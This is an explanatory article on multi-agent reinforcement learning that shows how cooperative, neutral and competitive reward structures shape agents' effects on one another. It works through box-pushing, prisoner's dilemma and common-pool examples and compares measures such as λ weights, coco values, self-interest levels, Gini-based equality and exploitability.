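# How cooperative, neutral and competitive reward structures change outcomes for agents that influence one another

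## What it means for one agent to affect another's reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might be robots in a warehouse, cars on a road, trading programs in a market or software assistants that work for different people. Each agent collects rewards, which are numbers that measure how well its own task is going. Because the agents share an environment, one agent's actions can raise or lower the rewards that the others can still collect. Whether this gives the first agent a reason to act differently depends on how its own rewards relate to theirs. The relation can make the agents partners or rivals, or it can let them help or harm one another without affecting their own rewards.

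### One agent and its return

In the single-agent case, the environment is in some state at each time step. The state is a full description of everything that affects what happens next, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent chooses an action, then the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process.

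An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at most tasks, since a good move often pays off later. What it tries to maximize instead is its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes now, as 0.9 if it comes one step later, and as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it is two steps away. A sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ therefore has the return

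$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Discounting keeps this sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One can also read γ as the chance that the process continues for another step, so γ = 0.9 describes a task with a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step.

Because chance affects the return, the agent maximizes its expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent rational if it does this. A rational agent in this sense can be considerate or ruthless toward others, depending on its rewards.

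The choice of γ strongly affects how much delayed rewards count. A reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.005 of its undiscounted value when γ is 0.9, and about 0.6 when γ is 0.99. With a low discount factor, harm that reaches someone slowly can therefore have almost no effect on the calculation.

### Several agents and a Markov game

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by sets of agents and states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor. Unlike in the single-agent case, all the agents act at once, and the probability of each next state depends on their joint action (the list of every agent's action). Each agent also has its own reward function,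 which may depend on the whole joint action, not just the agent's own action.

Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. Agent $i$'s expected discounted return is then

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n$ are the actions of the $n$ agents. The same quantity appears in work on very different kinds of agent: *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for agents built on language models.

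Agent $i$ controls only one of the two arguments on the left-hand side, so it usually has no policy that is best whatever the other agents do. For example, the best side of the road to drive on is the side that the others use. An agent can still have a best response, which is a policy that does at least as well as any other against given policies of the rest, and *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) splits the policies into $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ for this purpose. In this notation, agent $j$ affects agent $i$ if changing only $\pi_j$ changes $J_i$.

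Theorists often simplify further. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, focuses on policies that depend only on the current state and the step number. Real agents rarely see the whole state, let alone other agents' reward functions. Du and colleagues note that research on partly conflicting interests mostly uses versions of the model in which each agent observes only part of what is going on.

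### Two channels of influence

Other agents' actions affect agent $i$'s return in two ways. They are inputs to the reward function $r_i$, and they help determine the next state, from which agent $i$ continues.

The first way one agent can affect another's reward is directly, with an effect that lasts only as long as the action. A passenger who talks loudly on the phone in a quiet train carriage spoils the journey of the person in the next seat, but only until the call ends. Coins, a small game that researchers often use, works the same way. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins that appear at random. An agent gets +1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent immediately loses 2 (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024, *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*).

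The second way one agent can affect another's reward is by changing the state of the environment they share. Suppose someone borrows the only ladder in the office, finishes with it in ten minutes and leaves it in a locked room all day. This harms no one until somebody else needs the ladder. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares on which agents move. An agent takes a tool from a shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so other agents who want the tool have to wait or never finish their tasks.

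A made-up example shows how this lowers a return. A second agent needs the tool for a job with a reward of 10, which it could finish in two steps. At γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the first agent keeps the tool for three more steps, the second agent finishes in five steps and its return falls to about 5.9. If the first agent never gives up the tool, the second agent's return is 0. The second agent's reward function is the same in all three cases.

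Many actions affect another agent's reward through both channels at once. When one agent takes the other's coin, it directly reduces the other's reward by 2 and also removes a coin the other could have picked up.

Zhou and colleagues turn the distinction into a measurement. They take the return that agent $j$ can expect given what agent $i$ actually did, and subtract the return that $j$ could expect on average over what $i$ usually does in that situation. In simplified notation, with a bar for that average,

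$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j = (r_j - \bar{r}_j) + \gamma\,(V_j - \bar{V}_j)$$

where $V_j$ is the return that $j$ can expect from the next state onward. The first bracket is the direct channel and the second is the state channel. The measure adapts an earlier one from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, who wanted teammates to seek out the places where they could make a difference to one another. Wang and colleagues also tried a purely statistical measure of how far one agent's behavior changes another's next state. That measure picked out points of interaction, but it could not tell the ones that mattered for reward from the ones that did not. You can change which door someone walks through without making them better or worse off.

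The bracketed terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel, and agents can affect each other's rewards even when the total is zero. For example, at γ = 0.9, an action that raises another agent's reward by 0.9 now and lowers its reward by 1 at the next step leaves that agent's return unchanged.

The other problem is choosing a baseline, since an effect is always measured against something. Zhou and colleagues compare an action with the agent's own habits. Taken literally, this means that an agent that takes the other's coin every time has no influence, because it did what it always does. Zhou and colleagues soften the problem by estimating the baseline from many past episodes instead of only the latest one, which makes it harder for an opponent to shift. In one of their variants, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use how well off the others could expect to be at the start. A drop below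 that level lowers the acting agent's reward, but a rise above it earns nothing extra. Both baselines seem to me to involve a judgment about what an agent owes to others, and the same act can look harmful under one and harmless under the other.

An agent can also affect another's reward through intermediaries. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, draw one graph for immediate effects on rewards and another for effects on states. In the second graph, an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can change the second's next state. If arrows run from A to B and from B to C, but not from A to C, A's action takes at least two steps to reach C. C's rewards before then don't depend on that action, so Le and Ta leave them out of A's learning signal. Later effects also carry less weight because of discounting. At γ = 0.9, a reward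 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one.

### The main settings

In a common-reward team, every agent receives the same reward. For example, warehouse robots form such a team if they all score a point whenever one of them completes an order. Du and colleagues also count agents as cooperative if they have different rewards but aim to raise the average.

In a zero-sum game, all the agents' rewards add up to zero, whatever the agents do. With two players, as in chess, one player's gain equals the other's loss. With three or more, two players can still gain together at the expense of a third.

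In mixed-motive games, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. These games include social dilemmas, where agents pursuing their own gain can leave everyone worse off.

An assistant that serves one person among others does not fit neatly into any of these. Its reward reflects the task its user gave it, but its actions also affect bystanders, people it does not serve and who had no say in its objective. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues model something close to this, with one agent that learns while the others follow fixed policies. They borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose objective covers only fetching coffee, and not the other customers, kills everyone in the shop who stands in its way. A more ordinary example is an assistant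 that books a slot someone else needs when another would have suited its user just as well.

### Why learning is harder when the others learn too

The simplest way to train several agents is to make them independent learners, each of which learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Q-learning, a common method for learning from reward, keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. In finite problems with one agent and a fixed environment, these estimates converge to the correct values under suitable conditions.

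Those guarantees assume that the environment doesn't change. If two independent learners play rock-paper-scissors and one starts to favor rock, the other learns to play paper. By the time it has learned this well, the first has switched to scissors, which beats paper. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Du and colleagues explain that whenever one agent's policy improves, the experience that other agents learn from changes. They report that independent learning performs worse as a result, though they also cite an argument that the constant change can help by pushing agents to explore behavior they would otherwise never try.

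Training all the agents as a single decision-maker would avoid the problem of each agent adapting to others that are still learning, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and ten such agents have about 60 million.

A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it. If one robot does something useful while another makes a mistake, both receive the same reward. Le and Ta compared shared and individual rewards in a foraging game. Agents trained with the shared reward learned to cooperate, but the noise in the learning signal can grow with the number of agents. Agents trained with individual rewards learned faster but risked settling on behavior that was poor for the group.

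That risk stems from the two channels. An independent learner adjusts its policy according to the effect on $J_i$ and ignores the effect on everyone else's return. It detects that it has blocked another agent only if the blockage lowers its own reward, and even then the signal may come too late to be useful. Zhou and colleagues point out that an action that teaches another agent a better habit brings a benefit only after that agent has updated its policy, perhaps many episodes later, while ordinary training assigns credit only within an episode.

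### Cooperative, neutral and competitive in plain words

Payoffs are cooperative when the agents' rewards are identical or rise and fall together. They are competitive when one agent's gain is another's loss. They are neutral when an agent neither gains nor loses from its effect on another, although "neutral" has other uses in this literature. The weight that an agent's objective gives to the rewards of others can place all three on one scale.

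The terms "cooperative", "neutral" and "competitive" describe how agents' rewards are related, not how much influence the agents have. If a worker leaves a borrowed ladder in a locked room, a colleague who needs it has to wait, but the effect on the borrower depends on how the two are paid. If they share a bonus for finishing all the work on the floor, the borrower loses money by keeping the ladder. If the bonus goes to whoever finishes first, the borrower gains by keeping it. If each is paid only for their own work, the borrower has no reason to return it or hide it, and will leave it wherever is easiest. If that is the locked room, the colleague waits just as long as when the two compete for the bonus.

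## Defining cooperative, neutral and competitive payoffs

Formal definitions of cooperative and competitive payoffs compare the agents' reward functions. In a common-reward game, $r_1(s,a) = \dots = r_n(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and joint action $a$. In a zero-sum game, $\sum_i r_i(s,a) = 0$ for every state and joint action. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests vision-language models in games, defines common-reward games as cooperative, zero-sum games as competitive, and all others as mixed-motive.

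Taken literally, both conditions exclude games that belong in their categories. Suppose two salespeople divide a fixed bonus of 10. Their rewards add up to 10, so under the VS-Bench definition the game would be mixed-motive. But subtracting 5 from each reward brings the sum to zero without changing either person's preferences. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a wider category, constant-sum, which includes zero-sum games as a special case. The condition for cooperation similarly excludes a firm in which one partner always earns exactly twice what the other earns. Their incomes differ, yet they agree about every decision.

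A game with no restriction on its rewards is general-sum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* classifies social dilemmas, markets, and systems whose agents have separate owners as general-sum. According to the paper, "optimal" has an unambiguous meaning only when all agents receive the same reward. Otherwise, the best outcome for one agent may be a poor one for another.

Practitioners use these terms more loosely. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, a blog post surveying test environments, adds the label "collaborative" for tasks where agents share an ultimate goal but receive different rewards. One example is a simulated warehouse where a robot earns a reward of 1 for each requested shelf it delivers. Strictly speaking, this is a general-sum game, because two robots can go after the same shelf and only one can deliver it.

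### One scale for the weight on others

A single number can describe many of the relations between shared reward and pure rivalry. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent an intrinsic reward $r_i$ for its own task and a weight $\lambda_i$ on the others. With $n$ agents, the reward that agent $i$ acts on is

$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

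so the agent maximizes its own reward plus λ times the others' average. A positive λ makes it willing to help, a negative λ makes it willing to harm, and at zero it ignores the others.

If every agent has λ = −1, the game is zero-sum. Agent $k$'s reward has weight 1 in its own objective and weight $-1/(n-1)$ in each of the other $n-1$ objectives, so the $n$ objectives sum to zero whatever the agents do. If every agent has λ = $n-1$, every reward has weight 1 in every objective. Each objective is then the sum of everyone's rewards, and the game has a common reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis note both special cases.

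The value of λ that produces a common reward therefore depends on the size of the group, and is 1 for two agents and 4 for five. An agent with λ = 1 in a group of five gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, so each other agent's reward counts a quarter as much as its own.

At λ = −1 the agents' objectives sum to zero, but the task's own rewards do not have to. For example, two drivers may both be able to get home on time, even if each cares only about arriving earlier than the other.

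The task also limits what λ can change. In a two-player zero-sum game, $r_2 = -r_1$, so player 1's objective is $(1-\lambda)r_1$. Any λ below 1 does not change the player's choices. At λ = 1, the objective is zero for every outcome, so a chess player who cared equally about both players' results would not mind who won.

Other researchers use related weights under other names, including credo weights (shares for oneself, one's team and everyone), social value orientation (a target balance between one's own reward and the others' average) and caring coefficients (a weight for each other agent).

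### A worked example with a box

Suppose agents A and B each earn a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal, and a box stands in A's way. The discount factor is 0.9. A has three options:

- A can go round the box, which delays its reward by three steps and gives it a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. B's path stays clear, and B gets 0.9² = 0.81.
- A can push the box, which saves it a step and raises its return to 0.81. The box lands in B's path, so B's reward comes after five steps and its return falls to 0.59.
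- A can spend an extra step wedging the box into the only doorway B can use. A's return is then 0.729 again, and B's is 0.

A return is a sum of discounted rewards, so if A uses the same discount factor for both agents, it can apply λ to the returns directly. The table shows the value of A's objective for each option.

| λ | Go round | Push | Block | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.539 | 1.40 | 0.729 | Go round |
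| 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 | Push |
| −1 | −0.081 | 0.22 | 0.729 | Block |

The indifferent agent reduces B's payoff by 0.22 to raise its own by 0.081. It gains nothing from B's loss, so it would go around if that route were shorter.

The values of λ at which A switches actions follow from the same numbers. Compared with pushing, going round lowers A's payoff by 0.081 and raises B's by 0.22, so A goes round when λ exceeds 0.081/0.22, or about 0.37. Blocking also lowers A's payoff by 0.081 but lowers B's by 0.59, so A blocks when λ is below about −0.14.

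Patience affects these two thresholds very differently. If γ is 0.99, losing a step reduces A's payoff by only about 0.01, while blocking still reduces B's by 0.95. A now starts to block at a λ of about −0.01, which represents very slight ill will. The threshold for going round falls only from 0.37 to 0.34, because delay also reduces B's payoff by less.

### Indifference and rivalry in a prisoner's dilemma

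In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$, with $b$ greater than $c$, and that defecting does nothing. The payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $b - c$ for each | $-c$ for the player, $b$ for the other |
| Player defects | $b$ for the player, $-c$ for the other | 0 for each |

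Whatever the other player does, switching from defecting to cooperating lowers a player's own reward by $c$ and raises the other's by $b$. The player's objective therefore changes by $-c + \lambda b$. This is positive when λ is above $c/b$, and at exactly $c/b$ the player is willing to do either. So an agent cooperates when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is 1/3, so agents with λ = 0 and λ = −1 both defect. The agent that doesn't care about the other player and the one that wants the other player to lose can't be told apart by their moves alone. The box example separates them because it includes blocking, which lowers A's own reward and is attractive only because B loses. A prisoner's dilemma has no such action, since defecting is also the best way for a player to raise its own reward.

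In larger groups, the threshold depends on how the benefit is distributed. If cooperating gives $b$ to each of the others, their average payoff rises by $b$ and the threshold is still $c/b$. If the others split a single $b$, their average payoff rises by only $b/(n-1)$, so the threshold becomes $(n-1)c/b$. With three players and the same cost and benefit as before, this second threshold is 2/3.

Motives are hard to infer from behavior. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even an observer who knows every agent's λ cannot fully recover the agents' intrinsic rewards by watching them in only one group. Watching the same agents in several groups can resolve this if the groups differ enough. In their experiments, agents that were supposed to act altruistically sometimes became adversarial when they relied on estimates that mixed up an agent's own rewards with its concern for others.

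### Three meanings of "neutral"

"Neutral" can describe an objective that ignores others (λ = 0). This is the earlier sense of the word, and it gives a definite prediction that the agent will do whatever is best for itself, with any effect on others a by-product. In the box example, the agent pushes the box. With a different floor plan, the same agent might leave B's path clear or move the box out of B's way by accident.

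"Neutral" can also mean that neither agent's actions affect the other's payoff, as when two robots work in separate buildings. Each robot then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. λ makes no difference, because A cannot change the part of its objective that λ multiplies, so even a spiteful robot behaves like an indifferent one. An experiment that used such payoffs as the neutral condition would show how agents behave alone, but not how indifferent agents treat others who are in their way.

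Suppose A has already reached its goal and has time left to move a box. Its own return is now the same whatever it does, but B's return still depends on A. Let λ be the weight that A's reward gives to B's return. A clears B's path if λ is even slightly positive and blocks the doorway if λ is slightly negative. When λ is exactly zero, all of A's options give it the same reward.

Self-interest then doesn't predict what A will do, since helping, blocking and choosing at random are all equally good for A. Its behavior will depend on how it breaks ties, which for a trained agent could come from a habit learned on another task, the random numbers that training started from, or a small weight on others' payoffs that its designers never intended. If such an agent helps, that is little evidence of how it would behave when helping lowered its own payoff.

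### The coco value

λ describes what an agent cares about, but a game also has a mix of motives of its own. For two players, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split every game into a team game and a zero-sum game:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} - \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2}$$

The team part is half the objective of an agent with λ = 1, and the competitive part is half the objective of an agent with λ = −1. Kalai and Kalai calculate each player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, from the best outcome of the team game. They add the value of the zero-sum game for player 1 and subtract it for player 2. The value of the zero-sum game is what player 1 can guarantee when both players try to outdo each other.

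In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns \$3 per customer and vendor 2 earns \$1. If both pick the same place, they share the customers equally. The beach is the better choice for each vendor whatever the other does, so both go there and earn \$300 and \$100. They would earn more in total if vendor 1 had the beach to itself and earned \$600 while vendor 2 earned \$80 at the airport. The coco value starts by splitting that \$680 equally, which gives each vendor \$340. The value of the competitive part is \$100 in vendor 1's favor, so vendor 1's share rises to \$440 and vendor 2's falls to \$240. To reach these payoffs, vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 \$160 to go to the airport.

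Both vendors gain from this deal, but the coco value can also reward an agent for its power to do harm. In the box example, the best total is 1.539, which comes from going round and gives each agent about 0.77 when split equally. The competitive part is largest when A blocks the doorway, and is then worth about 0.36 to A. The coco value is therefore 1.13 for A and 0.41 for B, which they reach when A goes round and B transfers about 0.41 to A. If A were indifferent to B, it would push the box and leave B with 0.59. B does worse under the agreement than with an indifferent neighbor because the coco value takes into account A's threat to block the doorway.

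The value requires players who can make binding agreements and pay each other, and Kalai and Kalai don't offer it as a description of how people behave. The split into two parts works for any number of players, but Kalai and Kalai explain in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) that their method for valuing the competitive part works only for two. In *Coco-Q* (2013), Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues extended the value to games with changing states and showed that a variant of Q-learning can learn it.

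### How much reward agents must exchange

Another measure is how much of their rewards agents must share before cooperation becomes rational. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use the example of villagers who log a common forest. Each villager gains from cutting one more tree, but the forest will degrade if they all do. They could sign a contract under which each keeps a share $s$ of their own wood and divides the rest equally among the others. Overlogging would then be less attractive, because each villager would keep less of what they cut and have a stake in what the others harvest later.

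After the exchange, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Dividing by $s$ gives the earlier objective with λ = $(1-s)/s$. The agents choose as they would if they cared about one another, but here they actually transfer reward. Shares cannot be negative, so the method covers only the part of the scale from indifference to common reward.

The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a player who cooperates loses $s$ and receives $3(1-s)$ from the other player. These amounts are equal at $s$ = 3/4, which corresponds to λ = 1/3, the same threshold as before.

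Other measures express this threshold in different numbers. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a multiple α of all agents' total reward, including the agent's own, to each agent's reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas, uses the ratio between the weight an agent places on one other agent's reward and the weight it places on its own.

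| Measure | Conversion to λ | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on others, λ | – | 1/3 |
| Share kept, $s$ (Willis and colleagues) | $(1-s)/s$ | 3/4 |
| Multiple of the total, α (Apt and Schäfer) | $(n-1)\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ | 1/2 |
| Ratio of weights, $q$ (Guo and colleagues) | $(n-1)q$ | 1/3 |

These measures can also differ in what counts as solving a dilemma. Apt and Schäfer require only that the best collective outcome be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own action. Willis and colleagues require that each agent prefer cooperation whatever the others do. In a Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters get 4 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so Apt and Schäfer's measure is zero. But a hunter who expects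 the other to defect will defect too, and Willis and colleagues find that the hunters must exchange a third of their rewards to remove this incentive to defect.

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level does not measure competition either. In a constant-sum game, every outcome has the same total payoff, so every outcome is collectively best. They show that the selfishness level is zero if such a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. A purely competitive game can therefore get the same score as a game with a common reward. The score is also zero if each player's payoff is the same in every outcome, because every outcome is then both an equilibrium and collectively best.

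When each agent affects only a few others, sharing rewards equally with everyone can mean giving away more than necessary. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which cooperating costs a player 1 and creates a benefit of 3 for others. If the benefit is split between both other players, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its reward before defecting becomes more profitable than cooperating. If the whole benefit goes to one neighbor, the limit is still 3/5 when players share equally with everyone, but it rises to 3/4 when each shares only with the player whose action affects it.

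These calculations need a small game with known payoffs. For larger games, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training. They started with selfish learners and increased the exchanged share in steps until the total reward was statistically no worse than the best they had measured. In Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left, the estimated level was between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, it was between 0.25 and 0.29. Converted to λ, these ranges are roughly 2 to 2.4 and 2.4 to 3, while a common reward for seven agents needs λ = 6. Each agent therefore had to count each of the others' rewards between a third and a half as much as its own.

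A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward everyone, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Even a selfish agent therefore does best in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone.

The estimates depend partly on the learning method. Agents learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing when Willis and colleagues started from agents that had trained alone, instead of agents that had already learned to be selfish together. The published levels are therefore better read as the amount of sharing that gets selfish learners to cooperate than as a fixed property of the game.

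An agent may refuse exchange even where it would help everyone. In the game of Chicken, each player wants the other to give way. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, a player who expects the other to cooperate can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the contract, so it has no reason to sign.

### When the weight depends on the other's intentions

With a single λ, an agent cares about others to the same degree, whoever they are and whatever they want. Villin and Dimitrakakis use this simplification. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* that it leaves out much of social life. In their model, a Social MDP, each robot has a physical goal, such as moving a log to a building site, and a social goal based on its estimate of the other robot's reward. An earlier version used one coefficient, much like λ, that was positive for helping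 and negative for hindering. The newer version covers five kinds of interaction: cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange.

Cooperation and conflict are the only types of interaction in which a robot applies a fixed coefficient to the other robot's reward. A cooperating robot always adds the other's estimated reward to its own, and a robot in conflict always subtracts it. A competing robot subtracts the other's reward if the other seems hostile or competitive, but adds it if the other seems cooperative. Exchange is possible only if both robots want it.

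Tejwani and colleagues tested the model in a gridworld with 72 scenarios and asked 12 people to identify the interaction in each video. Viewers chose the intended interaction 82 percent of the time. They were right in over 90 percent of the cooperation and conflict cases and 88 percent of the exchange cases, but only 72 percent of the coercion cases and 62 percent of the competition cases. The exchange result is the best evidence that people recognize interactions other than helping and hindering. The evidence that they recognize competition as a separate type is weaker.

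The objection is convincing against a fixed λ, but letting λ change with an agent's beliefs about its partner could answer part of it. A competing robot would then switch between a positive and a negative weight. The scale has more trouble with an agent that wants to help someone who is trying to help a third person. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula, λ multiplies only the others' intrinsic rewards, so an agent helping a nurse would help with the nurse's own tasks but leave out the nurse's concern for the patient. A Social MDP can represent that concern because its estimate of the other agent's reward can include that agent's social goals.

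An agent's behavior can depend on a partner's intentions even when its objective does not. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit and expects customers to return has reason to be polite to those who pay on time and curt with those who don't. To find out whether the shopkeeper also values customers' welfare for its own sake, one would have to watch how the shopkeeper treats a customer who won't be back.

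## How outcomes are measured

Training rewards can't show which reward structure led to better outcomes, because each structure calculates the reward differently. In the box example, going round the box was worth 1.539 to A when λ was 1 (cooperative), 0.729 when λ was 0 (neutral) and −0.081 when λ was −1 (competitive), even though A and B moved in exactly the same way each time and reached their goals after the same number of steps.

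Researchers compare results by scoring every group in the rewards of the original task, or by counting specific actions the agents take, instead of using the training payoffs.

It isn't always obvious whether gifts between agents count as part of the original task's reward. In Clean Up, one agent might only clean the river while another picks apples and gives the cleaner half of its reward. The two do equally well if gifts count, but the cleaner gets nothing if they don't. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) leaves gifts out because they are not part of the reward that the task defines. This makes sense if a gift is only a number in the training signal. But if agents hand over something they can use, leaving it out makes the group look more unequal than it is.

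### Total, equality and the worst-off agent

The simplest score for a group is its collective return, the sum or average of all the agents' returns in the original rewards. To see how evenly the agents share it, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, calculate equality as one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality:

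$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{N\,(R_1 + \dots + R_N)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total undiscounted reward over an episode. The numerator adds up the reward gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair once. A third score is the return of the worst-off agent. In a contest, the margin, an agent's own return minus its rival's, may matter instead.

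Suppose two agents can end up with returns of (6, 6), (11, 3) or (9, 0). For (11, 3), dividing the gap of 8 by twice the total return, 2 × 14 = 28, gives a Gini index of 0.29. Equality is one minus this index, or 0.71.

| Returns | Total | Equality | Worst-off agent | First agent's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| (11, 3) | 14 | 0.71 | 3 | 8 |
| (9, 0) | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 9 |

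The outcome (11, 3) is best by total return, and (6, 6) is best by equality or the worst-off agent's return. The outcome (9, 0) is best by the first agent's margin over the second, even though the first agent earns 2 less than it would at (11, 3).

Kim and Sycara use a family of scores in which a parameter α sets how much extra weight goes to agents with low returns. At α = 0 the score is the total return. At α = 1 it ranks outcomes by the geometric mean of the returns, and as α grows further, the ranking approaches one based only on the worst-off agent's return. The geometric means in the example are 6, about 5.7 and 0, so (6, 6) ranks just above (11, 3) at α = 1.

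A group can earn a high total return that is split very unevenly. Kim and Sycara trained four agents in Clean Up to maximize their average return, with two starting near the apples and two near the waste. One agent learned to take most of the apples while another mainly cleaned, and equality across the four agents was 0.44. Kim and Sycara also designed a training method to balance individual and collective returns. It produced about the same average return, with an equality of 0.78.

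Equality has the opposite weakness, since a group in which everyone has nothing is perfectly equal. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a study of how to share out a common pool, found the lowest Gini values after welfare had collapsed. When all returns are zero, the Gini formula divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small number to the denominator, so a group with no returns has a Gini index of zero and an equality of 1.

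Equality scores are also hard to compare between groups of different sizes. If one agent has everything, equality is 0.5 in a group of two but 0.1 in a group of ten. Negative returns can also push scores outside their usual range. Kim and Sycara report a Gini index of 0.509 for two selfish agents in a version of Coins, which is possible only if one of them has a negative return.

The worst-off agent's return avoids both these problems, but it leaves out the other agents' returns. It is 3 for both (3, 3) and (11, 3), and in a large group it can depend on one agent's bad luck.

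Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed motives. They trained selfish agents in an early version of Commons Harvest, in which each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. The agents first learned to harvest so fast that the apples ran out, and at the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. Their collective return later recovered to slightly above its original level. During the recovery, the agents zapped one another more often, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. Perolat and colleagues detected this by tracking "peace", the average number of agents not removed by a beam, which fell throughout the recovery. From the collective return alone, a reader might have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

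*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) takes the same approach for language models that share a resource. It reports efficiency and equality, as well as how long the resource lasts and what percentage of actions take more than the resource can sustain.

### Margin and exploitability

With two agents, the margin is the same as the objective of an agent with λ = −1. It doesn't measure how well off the agents are, so (9, 0) and (109, 100) get the same score. It also depends heavily on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors by the largest possible margin, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern and chooses paper.

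Exploitability takes the opponent's skill out of the score by asking how much a player could gain against a fixed policy. In the definition from *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, each player's incentive to deviate is

$$\delta_i = \max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

NashConv is the amount each player would gain by switching to a best response, summed over all players. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) interprets it as a distance from a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player constant-sum game, exploitability is half of NashConv.

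Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each averages zero. A player who switched to always playing paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, gaining 0.25 per round. The other player could gain the same amount by switching instead, so NashConv, the sum of the two gains, is 0.5, and exploitability, their average, is 0.25. If both chose all three moves equally often, exploitability would be zero.

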